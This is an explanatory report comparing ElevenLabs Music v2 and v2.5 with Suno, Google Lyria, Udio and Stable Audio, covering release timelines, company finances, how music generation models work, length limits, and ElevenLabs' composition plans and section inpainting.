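# ElevenLabs Music v2 compared with Suno and other AI music generators

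## The release of Music v2 and the rivals it met

A music generator is a model that produces a finished audio recording from a text description, lyrics or another piece of audio. A user might enter "slow country ballad about a lost dog, female singer" and get back a song with instruments and vocals. The software also writes the lyrics unless the user supplies them. *Songs Made to Order*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that two early services, Suno and Udio, produced two separate full-band recordings for every prompt, with vocals and instrumental solos, and let users either generate lyrics or paste in their own. Users of Suno's newest models can also start with a voice memo, a picture or a video, according to *Introducing v6* by the company's chief executive, Shulman (2026).

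AI music generators produce a recording rather than a score, which makes small corrections awkward. A composer can rewrite a single bar of a score, but in a recording the singer, drums and guitar are already mixed together, and a new prompt produces a different song without the parts the user wanted to keep. Much of what the vendors announced in 2026 is meant to work around this problem, and a few terms recur in those announcements. A section is a structural part of a song, such as an intro, verse, chorus or bridge. Inpainting means regenerating a chosen stretch of a recording while keeping the rest. A stem is a separate audio track for one part of the song, such as the vocals or drums, which a producer can mute, replace or process without affecting the others. An API (application programming interface) lets another company's software call the model directly, so that a game or video editor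 can request music without anyone opening the generator's website.

ElevenLabs, whose main business is synthetic speech, released Music v2 on 26 May 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs adds section-by-section song editing to ElevenMusic*. In *Introducing Music v2*, the company promised better vocals, instrumentation and arrangement in every genre. It said the model could move from opera to heavy metal and back within a single song, sustain fast rap and dense lyrics, and place non-musical sound effects inside a track. Users could build a song section by section, and improved inpainting let them change a bridge without touching the chorus. ElevenLabs also claimed more reliable results across a growing list of languages, and it cut its prices.

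These are ElevenLabs' claims about its own product, and the announcement contains no measurements and names no competitor. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera-to-metal transitions without losing musical coherence* repeated much the same list of features. The press described Music v2 as a challenger to Suno, but whether that description is accurate depends on which ElevenLabs product and which Suno version are compared.

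### One model, three products

ElevenLabs offers its music models through three products. ElevenMusic is a consumer app for making, remixing and sharing songs. ElevenCreative is a production platform for media and brands, and ElevenAPI is the developer service.

The clearest account of the difference between the two products with a user interface is White (2026), in *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative*. White leads growth for ElevenMusic and so is hardly a neutral guide to its merits, but the description of what each product contains is concrete. In ElevenMusic the song is the end product. Users write or paste lyrics, save styles of their own, and publish the result or take it elsewhere. Four functions exist only there:

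- remixing of tracks by a community of independent artists
- Muse, a conversational co-writer
- Composer, an editor for single sections
- direct saving to the streaming service SoundCloud

In ElevenCreative, music is one part of a larger project, on a timeline with voiceover, captions and sound effects. The software can also score a video automatically. White's examples are advertisements, trailers, podcast intros and background music. ElevenCreative and ElevenMusic can both produce full songs with vocals, but they differ in the work that surrounds the song. Their subscriptions are also separate, so an ElevenMusic Pro plan adds no credits to an ElevenLabs account, and ElevenLabs credits can't be used in ElevenMusic.

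On launch day Music v2 was live in ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative, but ElevenLabs listed the API as "coming soon" and invited companies to ask its sales team about early access. General access came twenty days later with the changelog of 15 June, as Nishimura (2026) noted in *I Tried Out the New Ability to Generate Audio Data*. Developers could then select the new model for generating, streaming and uploading music. Nishimura, who works at the Japanese firm Classmethod, tried it from a command line on 17 June, requesting a ten-second city-pop instrumental for a product demo and receiving a 10.5-second MP3 file. This was a very small test, but it illustrates how an API lets software request music directly, which a shop, a game or an advertising tool could do thousands of times a day.

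ElevenLabs also reaches musicians through other companies' software. In May it partnered with Splice, a platform for sound samples, which is building creative tools on ElevenLabs' music models. AI Musicpreneur, a site on AI and the music business, reported that the tools are called Variations, Craft and Magic Fit and that the deal came one week before Music v2. The design platform Picsart says in *ElevenLabs Music v2* that it is among the first creative platforms to offer the model, which it lists in a collection of 36 audio models. Splice's integration is deeper because it is building ElevenLabs' technology into its own tools.

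### The five companies

ElevenLabs entered the music field late, in August 2025, according to Sacra's *$147M/year GarageBand for AI music production* (2025), a profile of Suno by a firm that researches private companies. Sacra reports that Suno had been emerging as the clear leader in text-to-song generation since the end of 2024. ElevenLabs already had a synthetic voice business with corporate customers and a developer service. It signed agreements with rights holders, whereas Suno and Udio had launched without any.

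Suno, a Massachusetts startup, makes only music products. It sells subscriptions to people who want to make songs, from hobbyists to professional producers. Since September 2025 it has also offered Suno Studio, a browser-based digital audio workstation (software for arranging, editing and mixing recorded tracks on a timeline). Suno's latest generation has three versions. Shulman describes v6 as the precise one, for users who know what they want, and v6-wild as less predictable, for users looking for ideas. Both require a paid subscription, while v6-mini is faster and open to everyone.

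Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, makes the Lyria family of music models. Google has added Lyria 3 to products that people already use for other things, including its general chatbot, the Gemini app, where it turned text or images into short songs, and a feature of YouTube Shorts. Google also has a dedicated song-making platform, Flow Music, which it includes in its paid AI subscriptions. *Gemini's Music Generator*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Lyria 3 marks its output with a hidden watermark called SynthID. Anyone can upload an audio file to the Gemini app to check whether a Google model generated it.

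Udio launched its web-based generator a few months after Suno's debut. *Songs Made to Order* described its styles as ranging "from barbershop to heavy metal". Udio is now rebuilding its service. Sacra reported that it settled a lawsuit with Universal Music Group, the world's largest music company, by ending users' ownership of what they made. Лубнина (2026), in *Еще недавно это звучало бы безумно*, a commentary for the Russian radio station Kommersant FM, describes the apparent terms of Udio's settlements as a subscription service in which everything users create stays on the platform and participating artists are paid. Udio has promised the new service for 2027, so it will not be available for comparison with Music v2 in 2026.

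Stability AI, the London company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, also develops a family of audio models called Stable Audio, now in version 3.0. It has released open weights (parameters that anyone may download and run, subject to a licence) for some of its models.

### The order of releases

The timeline below lists the main releases from 2025 on. The dates for Google's models come from *谷歌发布Lyria 3.5 AI音乐生成模型 聚焦人声与创作控制* (易, 2026, on the Chinese site 3DM), *Google's Lyria 3.5 sets the tempo for 'creative control' in Flow Music* (Diaz, 2026) and *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* (Constantin, 2026). The dates for the editing tools come from Music Business Worldwide.

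| Date | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | ElevenLabs | First Eleven Music model |
| 2025 | Suno | v5 |
| September 2025 | Suno | Suno Studio |
| February 2026 | Google | Lyria 3 |
| March 2026 | Google | Lyria 3 Pro, for longer songs |
| 26 May 2026 | ElevenLabs | Music v2 in ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative |
| 15 June 2026 | ElevenLabs | Music v2 in the API |
| By mid-June 2026 | Suno | v5.5 in use |
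| 24 July 2026 | Google | Song generation and editing in Spaces, a tool within Flow Music |
| 29 July 2026 | Google | Lyria 3.5 in Flow Music |
| 13 August 2026 | Suno | Studio 2.0 |
| 25 August 2026 | ElevenLabs | Composer, in ElevenMusic |
| By 4 September 2026 | Google | Lyria 3.5 in the Gemini app |
| 9 September 2026 | Suno | v6, v6-wild and v6-mini |
| 11 September 2026 | ElevenLabs | Music v2.5, in ElevenMusic |

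By mid-June, the week when ordinary developers could first call Music v2, Suno's users already had v5.5. A comparison of Music v2 with Suno v5 that summer therefore set ElevenLabs' best model against one that Suno had superseded, and any advantage it showed for ElevenLabs should be discounted.

The products were not quite level either. In May, ElevenLabs had a model capable of regenerating one section of a song, but Suno had been selling a complete production environment for eight months. ElevenLabs spent the summer closing that gap. Between June and August it added one tool after another to ElevenMusic:

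- Mixes on 18 June
- Tools on 2 July
- Vocals on 22 July
- References on 23 July
- a library of AI sounds and loops on 13 August
- Composer on 25 August

Music Business Worldwide wrote only of this last step that it "moves ElevenLabs closer into competing with Suno", and it seems fairer to date the rivalry from then. Music v2 gave ElevenLabs the model it needed, and the app became a plausible alternative to Suno's about three months later. By then Suno had released a second version of Studio, twelve days before Composer, and Google had added section replacement and track extension to Flow Music in July.

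Both companies then changed their main models within three days in September. Shulman wrote that Suno would retire its previous models as v6 rolled out and "move Suno entirely onto the v6 generation", so tests of v5 or v5.5 describe models that Suno is withdrawing. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) traces the retirement to Suno's settlement with Warner Music Group in November 2025. Suno had already told Reuters in June that its first model developed with Warner would begin to arrive in the coming months. According to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), the v6 models are the first that Suno has developed under its music-industry partnerships, and Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, called them faster and better in quality.

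ElevenLabs handled its own model change more gently. In *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet*, Mulliner (2026) wrote that v2.5 had become the default in ElevenMusic for songs that start from a prompt or a reference track, but that "Music v2 isn't going anywhere". Mulliner claimed richer melodies, more natural-sounding instruments and greater depth, again without measurements. The announcement covers only ElevenMusic, and Mulliner made no commitment about ElevenCreative or the API. Readers of claims about "ElevenLabs' music model" made after 11 September therefore need to know which product the writer used. Findings about v2 from the summer are only a rough guide to v2.5.

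As of early December 2026, the current models are Suno v6, Music v2.5 and Lyria 3.5, which Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3.5* page calls the lab's most advanced music model. Since September, the news has been about a different kind of product, which lets fans rework songs by artists who have agreed to take part. On 10 September, ElevenLabs (2026) announced an agreement with Universal, its first with a major label, and a platform for remixes, mashups and new interpretations of participating artists' tracks. Лубнина found that ElevenLabs had still given no details of the platform by mid-November. Suno also plans opt-in experiences around individual artists. Spotify entered this market in May with a Universal deal that lets its subscribers make AI covers and remixes, and it already has the listeners that the startups would need to attract.

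### How large the companies are

Suno and ElevenLabs both report annual recurring revenue, which is current subscription and contract income projected over a year. Of the figures below, Sacra's are an outside firm's estimates, those for early 2026 are the companies' own, and the latest for ElevenLabs are from press reports that Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs in early talks to raise at $33B valuation, report says* (2026) relayed on 28 November. The main source for Suno's June funding round is Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026).

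| Date | Company | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Suno | $45 million recurring revenue; $500 million valuation | Sacra |
| September 2025 | Suno | $147 million recurring revenue | Sacra |
| November 2025 | Suno | $2.45 billion valuation | Reuters |
| End of 2025 | ElevenLabs | $350 million recurring revenue | Music Business Worldwide |
| February 2026 | Suno | $300 million recurring revenue; 2 million paid subscribers | Music Business Worldwide |
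| February 2026 | ElevenLabs | $11 billion valuation | Music Business Worldwide |
| May 2026 | ElevenLabs | Over $500 million recurring revenue | Music Business Worldwide |
| June 2026 | Suno | $5.4 billion valuation | Reuters |
| September 2026 | ElevenLabs | $600 million recurring revenue, reportedly | Music Business Worldwide |
| November 2026 | ElevenLabs | $700 million recurring revenue, reportedly; early talks at a $33 billion valuation | Music Business Worldwide |

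By these numbers, ElevenLabs is much larger than Suno, and a $33 billion valuation would be about six times Suno's in June. But the numbers are almost useless for comparing the two music businesses, because ElevenLabs' revenue covers everything it sells. In May, the company attributed its growth to enterprises deploying voice agents, which are programs that hold spoken conversations with customers. It added roughly $150 million of recurring revenue between the end of 2025 and May, about half of Suno's total in February, and did not credit music for the increase.

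Suno's figures, by contrast, cover only music. Two million subscribers and $300 million work out to about $150 per subscriber a year, or $12.50 a month, as one would expect of a consumer subscription. Shulman also said in February that more than 100 million people had used Suno, so the company's income depends on roughly one in fifty of the people who have tried it.

No such calculation is possible for ElevenMusic because ElevenLabs does not disclose its subscriber numbers. The company has reported nearly 14 million tracks created by March 2026 and more than 4,000 independent and emerging artists using the platform by April. Neither figure gives a reliable estimate of subscribers, since one enthusiast can generate hundreds of tracks in a month and the artist count leaves out the hobbyists for whom the app is largely meant. Udio publishes neither user nor subscriber figures. Suno is probably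 the largest specialist by a wide margin, but the evidence for that is Suno's own numbers and the lack of comparable figures from its rivals.

It is uncertain how far AI music can grow. In June, Goldman (2026) reported in *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion* that people used Suno for everything from birthday songs to hospice tributes, but doubted that these uses yet added up to a sustainable multibillion-dollar business. Making a song for one's mother is also a different market from getting strangers to listen to it. Лубнина cites a Milton Partners poll in which 40% of Generation Z respondents in the United States and Britain said that AI music has no place on streaming services. AI songs have nonetheless established themselves in the Russian charts. Estimates of the AI-generated share of new uploads to music platforms there range from 5% to 40%, mostly because such songs are still hard to count.

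## How the models generate a song and how long it can be

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. At the CD rate of 44,100 samples a second, a four-minute song has about 10.6 million samples per channel, or about 21 million in stereo. Some early neural networks predicted each sample separately. Most current systems work on a much shorter description of the sound and turn it into audio only at the end.

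According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026), an encoder compresses recordings into a short sequence of latent frames, a decoder rebuilds audio from that sequence, and a separate generator learns to produce new sequences of the same kind. Some models build each frame from a fixed vocabulary of items called tokens.

The commercial vendors publish little about their designs, so the clearest descriptions of the process come from two papers by model developers. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability AI's latest family of models, which generate instrumental music and sound effects but not vocals. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model that can generate songs with vocals.

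### From a prompt to stereo sound

Stable Audio 3.0 uses an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together) called SAME. The encoder cuts a recording into patches of 256 samples and merges every 16 patches into one latent frame. Each frame covers 4,096 samples, so a second of music takes about 10.8 frames. A frame is a list of 256 numbers that represents both stereo channels. This makes the sequence 4,096 times shorter but shrinks the amount of data only 32-fold. Earlier autoencoders shortened the sequence by a factor of 1,024 to 2,048. Parker, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *SAME* that the stronger compression does not hurt the quality of the rebuilt audio. During training, two simple predictors also had to recover the notes and the left-right balance from the latent frames, which pushed the encoder to store musical information as well as texture.

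A language model called T5Gemma turns the prompt into 256 vectors, each representing a piece of the text in context. The software pads shorter prompts, cuts off longer ones, and adds a vector for the requested duration. Every layer of the generator can use these vectors. ACE-Step has separate encoders for the description of the song, the lyrics, and the timbre (tone colour) of a reference voice or instrument.

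There are two main ways to generate the latent frames. An autoregressive model produces one token after another, as a chatbot does, basing each on the ones before it. MusicGen, an open model that Meta released in 2023, represents each second of music as 50 frames of four tokens. The first token in each frame gives a rough version of the sound, and the other three correct it. A 30-second clip therefore takes 6,000 tokens, or 200 a second.

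A diffusion model starts with random noise for the whole length of the song and refines all the frames together. To train Stable Audio 3.0, Evans and colleagues mixed the latent frames of real recordings, *x*₀, with noise, *ε*, according to the formula

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *x*₀ + *t* *ε*,

where *t* runs from 0 (the clean recording) to 1 (pure noise). The network learned to predict *ε* − *x*₀, the direction that leads from the recording to the noise. To generate a song, the software begins at pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps, 50 of them in the basic version of the model.

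Fifty steps are slow, so Stability AI trained the network further to estimate the finished music directly. It first trained the network to imitate the results of the slower process, but this produced blurred averages. It then restored the detail using feedback from a second network, which compared generated music with real recordings. The finished model takes eight steps. In each one, it estimates the clean song and then adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise, so later steps can correct earlier mistakes.

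On an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, the medium-sized model took 3.87 seconds to generate two minutes of music before the extra training and 0.78 seconds after it. Its Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which measures how far the statistics of generated recordings are from those of real ones, also improved, falling from 0.143 to 0.107. Generating in a single step took only 0.27 seconds but raised the FAD to 0.258.

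ACE-Step combines both approaches. A language model first writes a plan with the tempo, key, duration and structure, and fills in the lyrics if the user has supplied only a vague idea. It also produces five coarse musical codes for every second of music. A diffusion model with about two billion parameters then turns the plan into latent frames at 25 a second. Modrzejewski and colleagues call this design a planner-renderer hybrid. They note that its weakness is that the renderer may receive plans during generation that differ from those in its training.

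Unlike instrumental music, a song with vocals needs its words to come in order and at the right moments. Gong and colleagues trained ACE-Step with a score based on the internal links between lyrics and music. The score rises when every part of the lyrics has its own place in the song, those places run forward in time, and the links are strong. They report that the score correlates at more than 95% with human judgements of how well words and music line up.

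The decoder then converts the frames into a waveform, with voice and instruments already mixed together. Strong compression risks degrading the sound, and Modrzejewski and colleagues write that such decoders tend to fall short on high frequencies, the timing relationships between parts of the sound wave, and the stereo image.

The last step is to write an audio file. ElevenLabs' developer page *Compose music* lists the default for the v2 models as an MP3 at 48,000 samples a second and 192 kilobits a second, up from 44,100 and 128 for Music v1. A four-minute song at the new setting takes up about 5.8 megabytes. ElevenLabs' help page *Eleven Music* still lists 44,100 samples a second at 128–192 kilobits, the figures The Decoder reported at launch, and also lists uncompressed WAV. Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3.5* lists stereo audio at 44,100 samples a second, as an MP3 or, for full-length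 songs, a WAV file. For the Gemini app, however, The Decoder's *Google brings AI music generation to Gemini with Deepmind's Lyria 3* gave 48,000.

These differences in sample rate matter very little. A rate of 44,100 samples per second can represent frequencies up to 22,050 hertz, which is beyond human hearing. How much of that range the model fills matters more. Evans and colleagues found that Woosh Flow, a rival sound-effects model, often left out the highest frequencies, and a high sample rate on the file cannot restore them.

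### What the vendors have disclosed

Of the three large vendors, Google has disclosed the most, though it amounts to one sentence. Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), a model card that also covers later versions, describes the architecture as "latent diffusion, applied to temporal audio latents". Lyria therefore belongs to the same broad family as Stable Audio 3.0. The card doesn't give the model's size, compression ratio or frame rate. Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3*, a guide for developers, adds that the system rewrites the prompt and plans the song's sections before generating any audio. This resembles ACE-Step's planning stage, but Google doesn't specify whether a separate language model does the planning.

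ElevenLabs documents what its models accept and return but not how they work. Developers can request a composition plan, edit it and send it back to be turned into music, so the service has a planning stage. A plan could guide either an autoregressive model or a diffusion model, so this doesn't show which type ElevenLabs uses to generate the music.

Suno discloses even less. In the v6 announcement, Shulman does not explain what changed inside the new models. Modrzejewski and colleagues class both Suno and Udio as closed commercial systems. *From Clip to Composition*, an older report on Udio, noted that Udio had shared few details about how it built its model. Any explanation of why a long Suno or ElevenLabs song goes wrong must therefore be inferred from models with published designs.

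### Why long songs are harder

The table below shows how long four minutes of music is in the units used by several systems. The last column gives the distance between a chorus that starts at 0:45 and its return at 3:00. MusicGen's figures are extrapolated to a full song from its published token rate.

| Representation | Units per second | Units in four minutes | Units between the two choruses |
|---|---|---|---|
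| Audio samples, one channel | 44,100 | 10,584,000 | 5,953,500 |
| MusicGen tokens | 200 | 48,000 | 27,000 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 latent frames | 25 | 6,000 | 3,375 |
| Stable Audio 3.0 latent frames | 10.8 | 2,584 | about 1,450 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 planning codes | 5 | 1,200 | 675 |

When the chorus returns, a listener expects the same tune in the same key, at a related tempo and from the same singer. The verse in between should have new words and perhaps a fuller arrangement. A model can get every transition between neighbouring frames right and still fail at this, because small changes in the voice every few seconds can add up to a different singer after two minutes. A major reason to compress audio heavily is that a shorter sequence makes it easier for the model to relate distant moments.

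Both documented models also have parts meant to keep a song consistent over its length. ACE-Step alternates between layers that use only nearby frames, to capture the attack of a drum or plucked string, and layers that use the whole song, to keep rhythm and melody consistent. Stable Audio 3.0 adds 64 vectors to the sequence as a shared memory available to every frame.

Evans and colleagues also added more noise to longer recordings during training. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so a long piece is still partly recognisable at a noise level that would hide a short one. Without the extra noise, the model would get too little training in constructing a long piece from almost nothing.

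Computing time limits song length less than one might expect. In a layer that relates every frame to every other, doubling a song's length quadruples the number of pairs, which is about 6.7 million for a four-minute song. Yet the large Stable Audio model took only 1.80 seconds to generate 6 minutes 20 seconds of music, compared with 0.81 seconds for two minutes.

To test quality, Evans and colleagues generated instrumental music at four lengths from captions in the Song Describer Dataset, a collection of two-minute tracks with human-written descriptions. They used FAD and the CLAP score, which measures how closely a recording matches its prompt (higher is better).

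| Length | FAD, medium | FAD, large | CLAP, medium | CLAP, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.163 | 0.171 | 0.392 | 0.390 |
| 2 minutes | 0.107 | 0.101 | 0.390 | 0.393 |
| 3 minutes 10 seconds | 0.116 | 0.100 | 0.362 | 0.373 |
| 6 minutes 20 seconds | 0.156 | 0.131 | 0.275 | 0.277 |

The models perform well up to just over three minutes. At the maximum length, their output matches the prompt about 30% less closely than at two minutes. Based on informal listening, Evans and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Most of the long recordings were ambient or classical, so a request for a long piece makes the model favour those styles even when the prompt asks for something else, such as punk.

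The FAD figures call for more caution because the reference tracks last two minutes, so some of the increase at the longest setting may come from comparing pieces of different lengths. Modrzejewski and colleagues also warn that FAD correlates only weakly with people's musical preferences. At the short end, the 20-second results suggest the same dependence on training data, since most of the short training examples were loops rather than songs.

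#### Drift, repetition and endings

Drift is the gradual loss of the voice, style or tempo with which a song began. It is a particular risk when a model continues existing music, because the new part connects to the old at only one end. Evans and colleagues tested this with two-minute tracks. In one test, the model kept the opening, 5 to 24 seconds long, and generated the rest. In another, it filled a gap of up to 24 seconds between two sections of the original music. The large model's new audio scored 0.667 for similarity to the missing original when it continued a track and 0.878 when it filled a gap, on a scale where 1 means identical in character.

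The comparison somewhat exaggerates the risk, because the continuation test required at least 96 seconds of new music from a short opening. A different continuation is not necessarily bad, and the music matched the text prompt more closely in that test (0.403 against 0.289). But a user who extends a song usually wants it to remain the same song, and in this test the model had less to guide it in keeping the song consistent.

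Autoregressive models can also drift because each token depends on the model's own earlier output, including its mistakes. At MusicGen's rate, an error in the first verse could influence tens of thousands of later tokens. The same dependence probably encourages repetition, since a phrase the model has just produced is strong evidence for what should come next. FAD and CLAP would not reliably detect this repetition, because a song whose second verse copies the first can still resemble real music statistically and match its prompt.

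An ending requires the model to wind the music down before the available time runs out. Evans and colleagues found that music tends to break off abruptly when it has to end exactly at the edge of the sequence. During training they therefore added stretches of silence after recordings, four seconds on average, so that the model learned to finish and then stay quiet. At generation time, the software reserves six extra seconds. For a song of *d* seconds it sets aside

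*L* = ⌈(*d* + 6) × 44,100 / 4,096⌉

latent frames, where the brackets mean rounding up. A four-minute song gets 2,649 frames instead of 2,584, and the software can trim the surplus afterwards. An autoregressive model has no such reserve and stops when it produces a special end token, which may come too early or too late.

### Maximum lengths

A vendor's length limit can refer to a single generation or to a song that the user has extended. The difference matters because each extension risks the drift described above. According to Suno's *How long will my song be?*, all three v6 models can produce up to eight minutes in a single generation, and the Extend function adds more music at the end.

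According to Suno's timeline of its models, the length limit rose from 1 minute 20 seconds for v2 in autumn 2023 to two minutes for v3, four for v3.5 and v4, and eight for v4.5 in May 2025. Suno's *Making Music*, a help page from the v5 period, also gives a limit of eight minutes before extending. The limit has therefore stayed the same through two new generations of models, perhaps because few people want a longer song.

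Sources give different maximum song lengths for ElevenLabs. At launch, The Decoder reported a maximum of five minutes for Music v2. However, *Compose music* accepts prompts for songs of 3 seconds to 10 minutes, and ElevenLabs' *Composition plans* gives the same range for both v2 and v2.5, which is now also available to developers. The *Eleven Music* help page, which also describes v2.5, still gives five minutes.

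The help page is probably out of date. An October 2025 copy of ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music*, from the time of Music v1, already gave the five-minute maximum and the same bit rates. *ElevenLabs Music*, documentation from the Chinese reseller UCloud, lists 600 seconds for v1 as well, so the ten-minute limit may be older than v2. *ElevenLabs Models*, a guide from Scenario, another platform that offers the models, also gives 3 to 600 seconds for v2.5. Developers can therefore assume a ten-minute limit, though users of the web interface may still find a lower one.

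Google's limits are much shorter. Google Cloud's *Lyria 2* lists a maximum of 32.8 seconds for the previous-generation model, and Lyria 3 Clip always produces 30 seconds. Google's *Lyria 3 Pro* gives a limit of three minutes, and Google's *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model* gives about the same limit for developers. The developer guides give a less precise length of "a couple of minutes" for both Lyria 3 Pro and Lyria 3.5, with the exact length depending on the prompt.

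| Model | Longest single generation | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v5 | 8 minutes | September 2025 (release) | Suno |
| Suno v6, v6-wild and v6-mini | 8 minutes | September 2026 (release) | Suno |
| ElevenLabs Music v2 | 5 minutes, reportedly | May 2026 (launch) | The Decoder |
| ElevenLabs Music v2 and v2.5, API | 10 minutes | November 2026 (documentation) | ElevenLabs |
| Lyria 3 Clip | 30 seconds, fixed | May 2026 (documentation) | Google |
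| Lyria 3 Pro | About 3 minutes | March 2026 (release) | Google |
| Lyria 3.5 | "A couple of minutes" | July 2026 (release) | Google |
| Stable Audio 3.0 small | 2 minutes, instrumental | May 2026 (release) | Evans and colleagues |
| Stable Audio 3.0 medium and large | 6 minutes 20 seconds, instrumental | May 2026 (release) | Evans and colleagues |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 10 minutes | February 2026 (release) | Gong and colleagues |

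The table omits Udio, whose replacement service is not due until 2027. Users of Udio's existing generator made songs by starting with a short clip and extending it.

Stability AI's limit of 6 minutes 20 seconds appears to come from the model's sequence length rather than any musical consideration. A sequence of 4,096 latent frames, a round number in computing, lasts 380.4 seconds, which is almost exactly the limit.

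A ten-minute ElevenLabs composition plan needs at least five chunks, because each chunk can last at most two minutes. The plan is still a single request, but ElevenLabs does not explain whether the model generates the chunks together or one after another. If it generates them one after another, the music could drift in much the same way as an extended song. For complex songs, ElevenLabs describes starting with a short duration as a common way of working.

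ElevenLabs' stated maximum song length is now ten minutes, compared with eight for Suno. At launch, its reported maximum was three minutes shorter than Suno's. The difference doesn't matter for an ordinary pop song of three or four minutes, and the extra length is useful mainly for film scores, long dance tracks and background music. Google's limit, however, may be too short even for some pop songs. A model also may not produce good music at its maximum length. Stability AI is the only vendor in the table that backs its limit with measurements at different durations, and its medium and large models did best at about half their maximum or less.

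## How Music v2 controls and regenerates single sections

Developers can request a song from Music v2 with either a prompt, which leaves the structure to the model, or a composition plan, which gives each part of the song its own words, length and style. The API doesn't accept both in the same request. Developers can also use the plan format to keep some parts of an existing song and replace others.

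### The composition plan

A plan for Music v2 or v2.5 is an ordered list of chunks, written in JSON, a text format for structured data. A chunk that generates new music has five main fields.

| Field | Contents | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| `text` | Section name, lyrics and short cues | |
| `duration_ms` | Length in milliseconds | 3,000 to 120,000 |
| `positive_styles` | Sounds and directions the user wants | 50 entries |
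| `negative_styles` | Sounds and directions to avoid | 50 entries; may be empty |
| `context_adherence` | How closely the chunk follows its neighbours | low, medium or high (the default) |

Punctuation separates the different kinds of instruction in the text field. Square brackets hold the section name, as in [Verse 1], and plain lines are lyrics. Round brackets hold sounds for the singer, such as (ooh), and curly braces hold short cues, such as {guitar solo}. ElevenLabs gives writing "soft female vocals" in round brackets among the lyrics as an example of a common mistake. That description belongs in the list of styles, presumably because the model might otherwise sing it.

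Styles are free text and must be in English, even if the lyrics are not. If a user enters copyrighted content as a style, the service returns an error with a suggested alternative. Users set the length of a chunk as an exact number, but the format has no separate fields for tempo, key, instruments or singer, so they can only request these through styles such as "120 BPM" or "C major".

A plan can contain up to 30 chunks of 3 to 120 seconds each, but the whole song can't exceed ten minutes. A ten-minute plan that uses all 30 chunks averages 20 seconds per chunk.

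The styles in the first chunk set the tone and genre of the whole song. ElevenLabs recommends at least six or seven styles in the early chunks. In its sample pop song, the first verse has eight, including the genre, the type of singer, the tempo and the key. Later chunks list only what changes, such as "bass joins in" for the second verse and "full band at maximum energy" for the chorus.

Context adherence controls how closely a chunk follows the music around it. The high setting is meant for smooth transitions, and the low setting lets a chunk differ from its surroundings. Every chunk in ElevenLabs' sample plans uses the high setting.

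The service drafts a plan from a prompt without charging credits, as Nishimura noted in the Classmethod test, so a developer can correct the structure before paying for any audio. Drafting a plan still requires an API key and has a rate limit.

#### The older Music v1 plan

Music v1 separated song-wide styles from section styles more clearly. In June 2026, ElevenLabs' developer reference page *Upload Music* described a v1 plan as starting with two lists of global styles, one for sounds wanted throughout the song and one for sounds to avoid. Each section then had its own two lists of local styles, a name, a duration and lyrics of up to 200 characters per line.

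Music v2 has no global lists, so a user now has to exclude vocals in every chunk to keep singing out of a whole piece, as ElevenLabs does in all three chunks of its sample film score. The description of the first chunk has to cover both that chunk and the overall genre of the song. This makes little difference to an ordinary pop song but is awkward for one that changes genre. In Music v1, a user could leave the genre out of the global lists and set it separately for each section.

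Music v1 let developers choose between exact section lengths and flexible ones that added up to the same total. According to AprovanLabs' third-party copy of the old documentation, flexible lengths generally gave better quality and faster responses. Nishimura reports that Music v2 always keeps to the lengths in the plan. ElevenLabs hasn't said whether exact lengths still reduce quality.

The API accepts plans in the old format only for Music v1, which ElevenLabs will remove on 31 January 2027. Developers who use that format will have to rewrite their plans before then.

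#### How closely the output follows the plan

Nishimura's June test produced three short pieces with Music v2.

| Piece | Planned sections, in seconds | Planned total | Length of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-pop instrumental | 3 + 4.5 + 3 | 10.5 s | 10.512 s |
| J-pop song | 4 + 8 + 6 + 11 + 3 | 32 s | 32.040 s |
| Orchestral game music | 12 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 3 | 45 s | 45.024 s |

The files are at most 40 milliseconds too long, probably because an MP3 at this sample rate stores sound in frames of 24 milliseconds. The larger error came from the planning stage. Nishimura asked for ten seconds of city pop, but the service drafted a plan for 10.5 seconds, which the model followed. Checking the plan before generating the audio helps when the length must be exact, as in an advertisement.

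The drafted plan also followed the first-chunk rule. It gave the genre and the tempo of 95 beats per minute only in the intro, and the other two chunks contained details such as a "funky walking bassline".

These results are encouraging, but Nishimura measured the length of whole files, not when each section began. A song can have the right total length even if its chorus starts two seconds late. The test also did not include inpainting. Nishimura thought the J-pop song "came out nicely" despite "some dubious parts", and advised against putting too many lyrics in one chunk.

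### Keeping some audio and regenerating the rest

Before Music v2, ElevenLabs had released an inpainting API for replacing sections, changing lyrics and making loops, and had let users of its website regenerate single sections. Music v2 improved the results, according to ElevenLabs, and introduced a simpler format.

That format adds a second kind of chunk. ElevenLabs' *Music inpainting* calls the two kinds generation chunks, which produce new audio from text and styles, and audio reference chunks, which insert a slice of a stored song unchanged. An audio reference chunk contains only the song's ID and the slice's start and end times. To edit a song, the developer writes a new plan with audio reference chunks for the parts to keep and generation chunks for the parts to replace.

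The song has to be in ElevenLabs' storage first. Developers can turn on storage when they generate a song, or upload an audio file, including one made elsewhere. For an uploaded file, *Upload Music* can return the time of every word and a composition plan extracted from the recording. The word times help developers avoid cutting in the middle of a word.

ElevenLabs demonstrates the method with a one-minute film trailer that has an intro, a build-up, a bridge and an outro. The second plan keeps the first 50 seconds as a single slice and generates a new ten-second outro with different words. A replacement can be longer or shorter than the original because the plan lists the parts in order, and the parts after it shift to fit.

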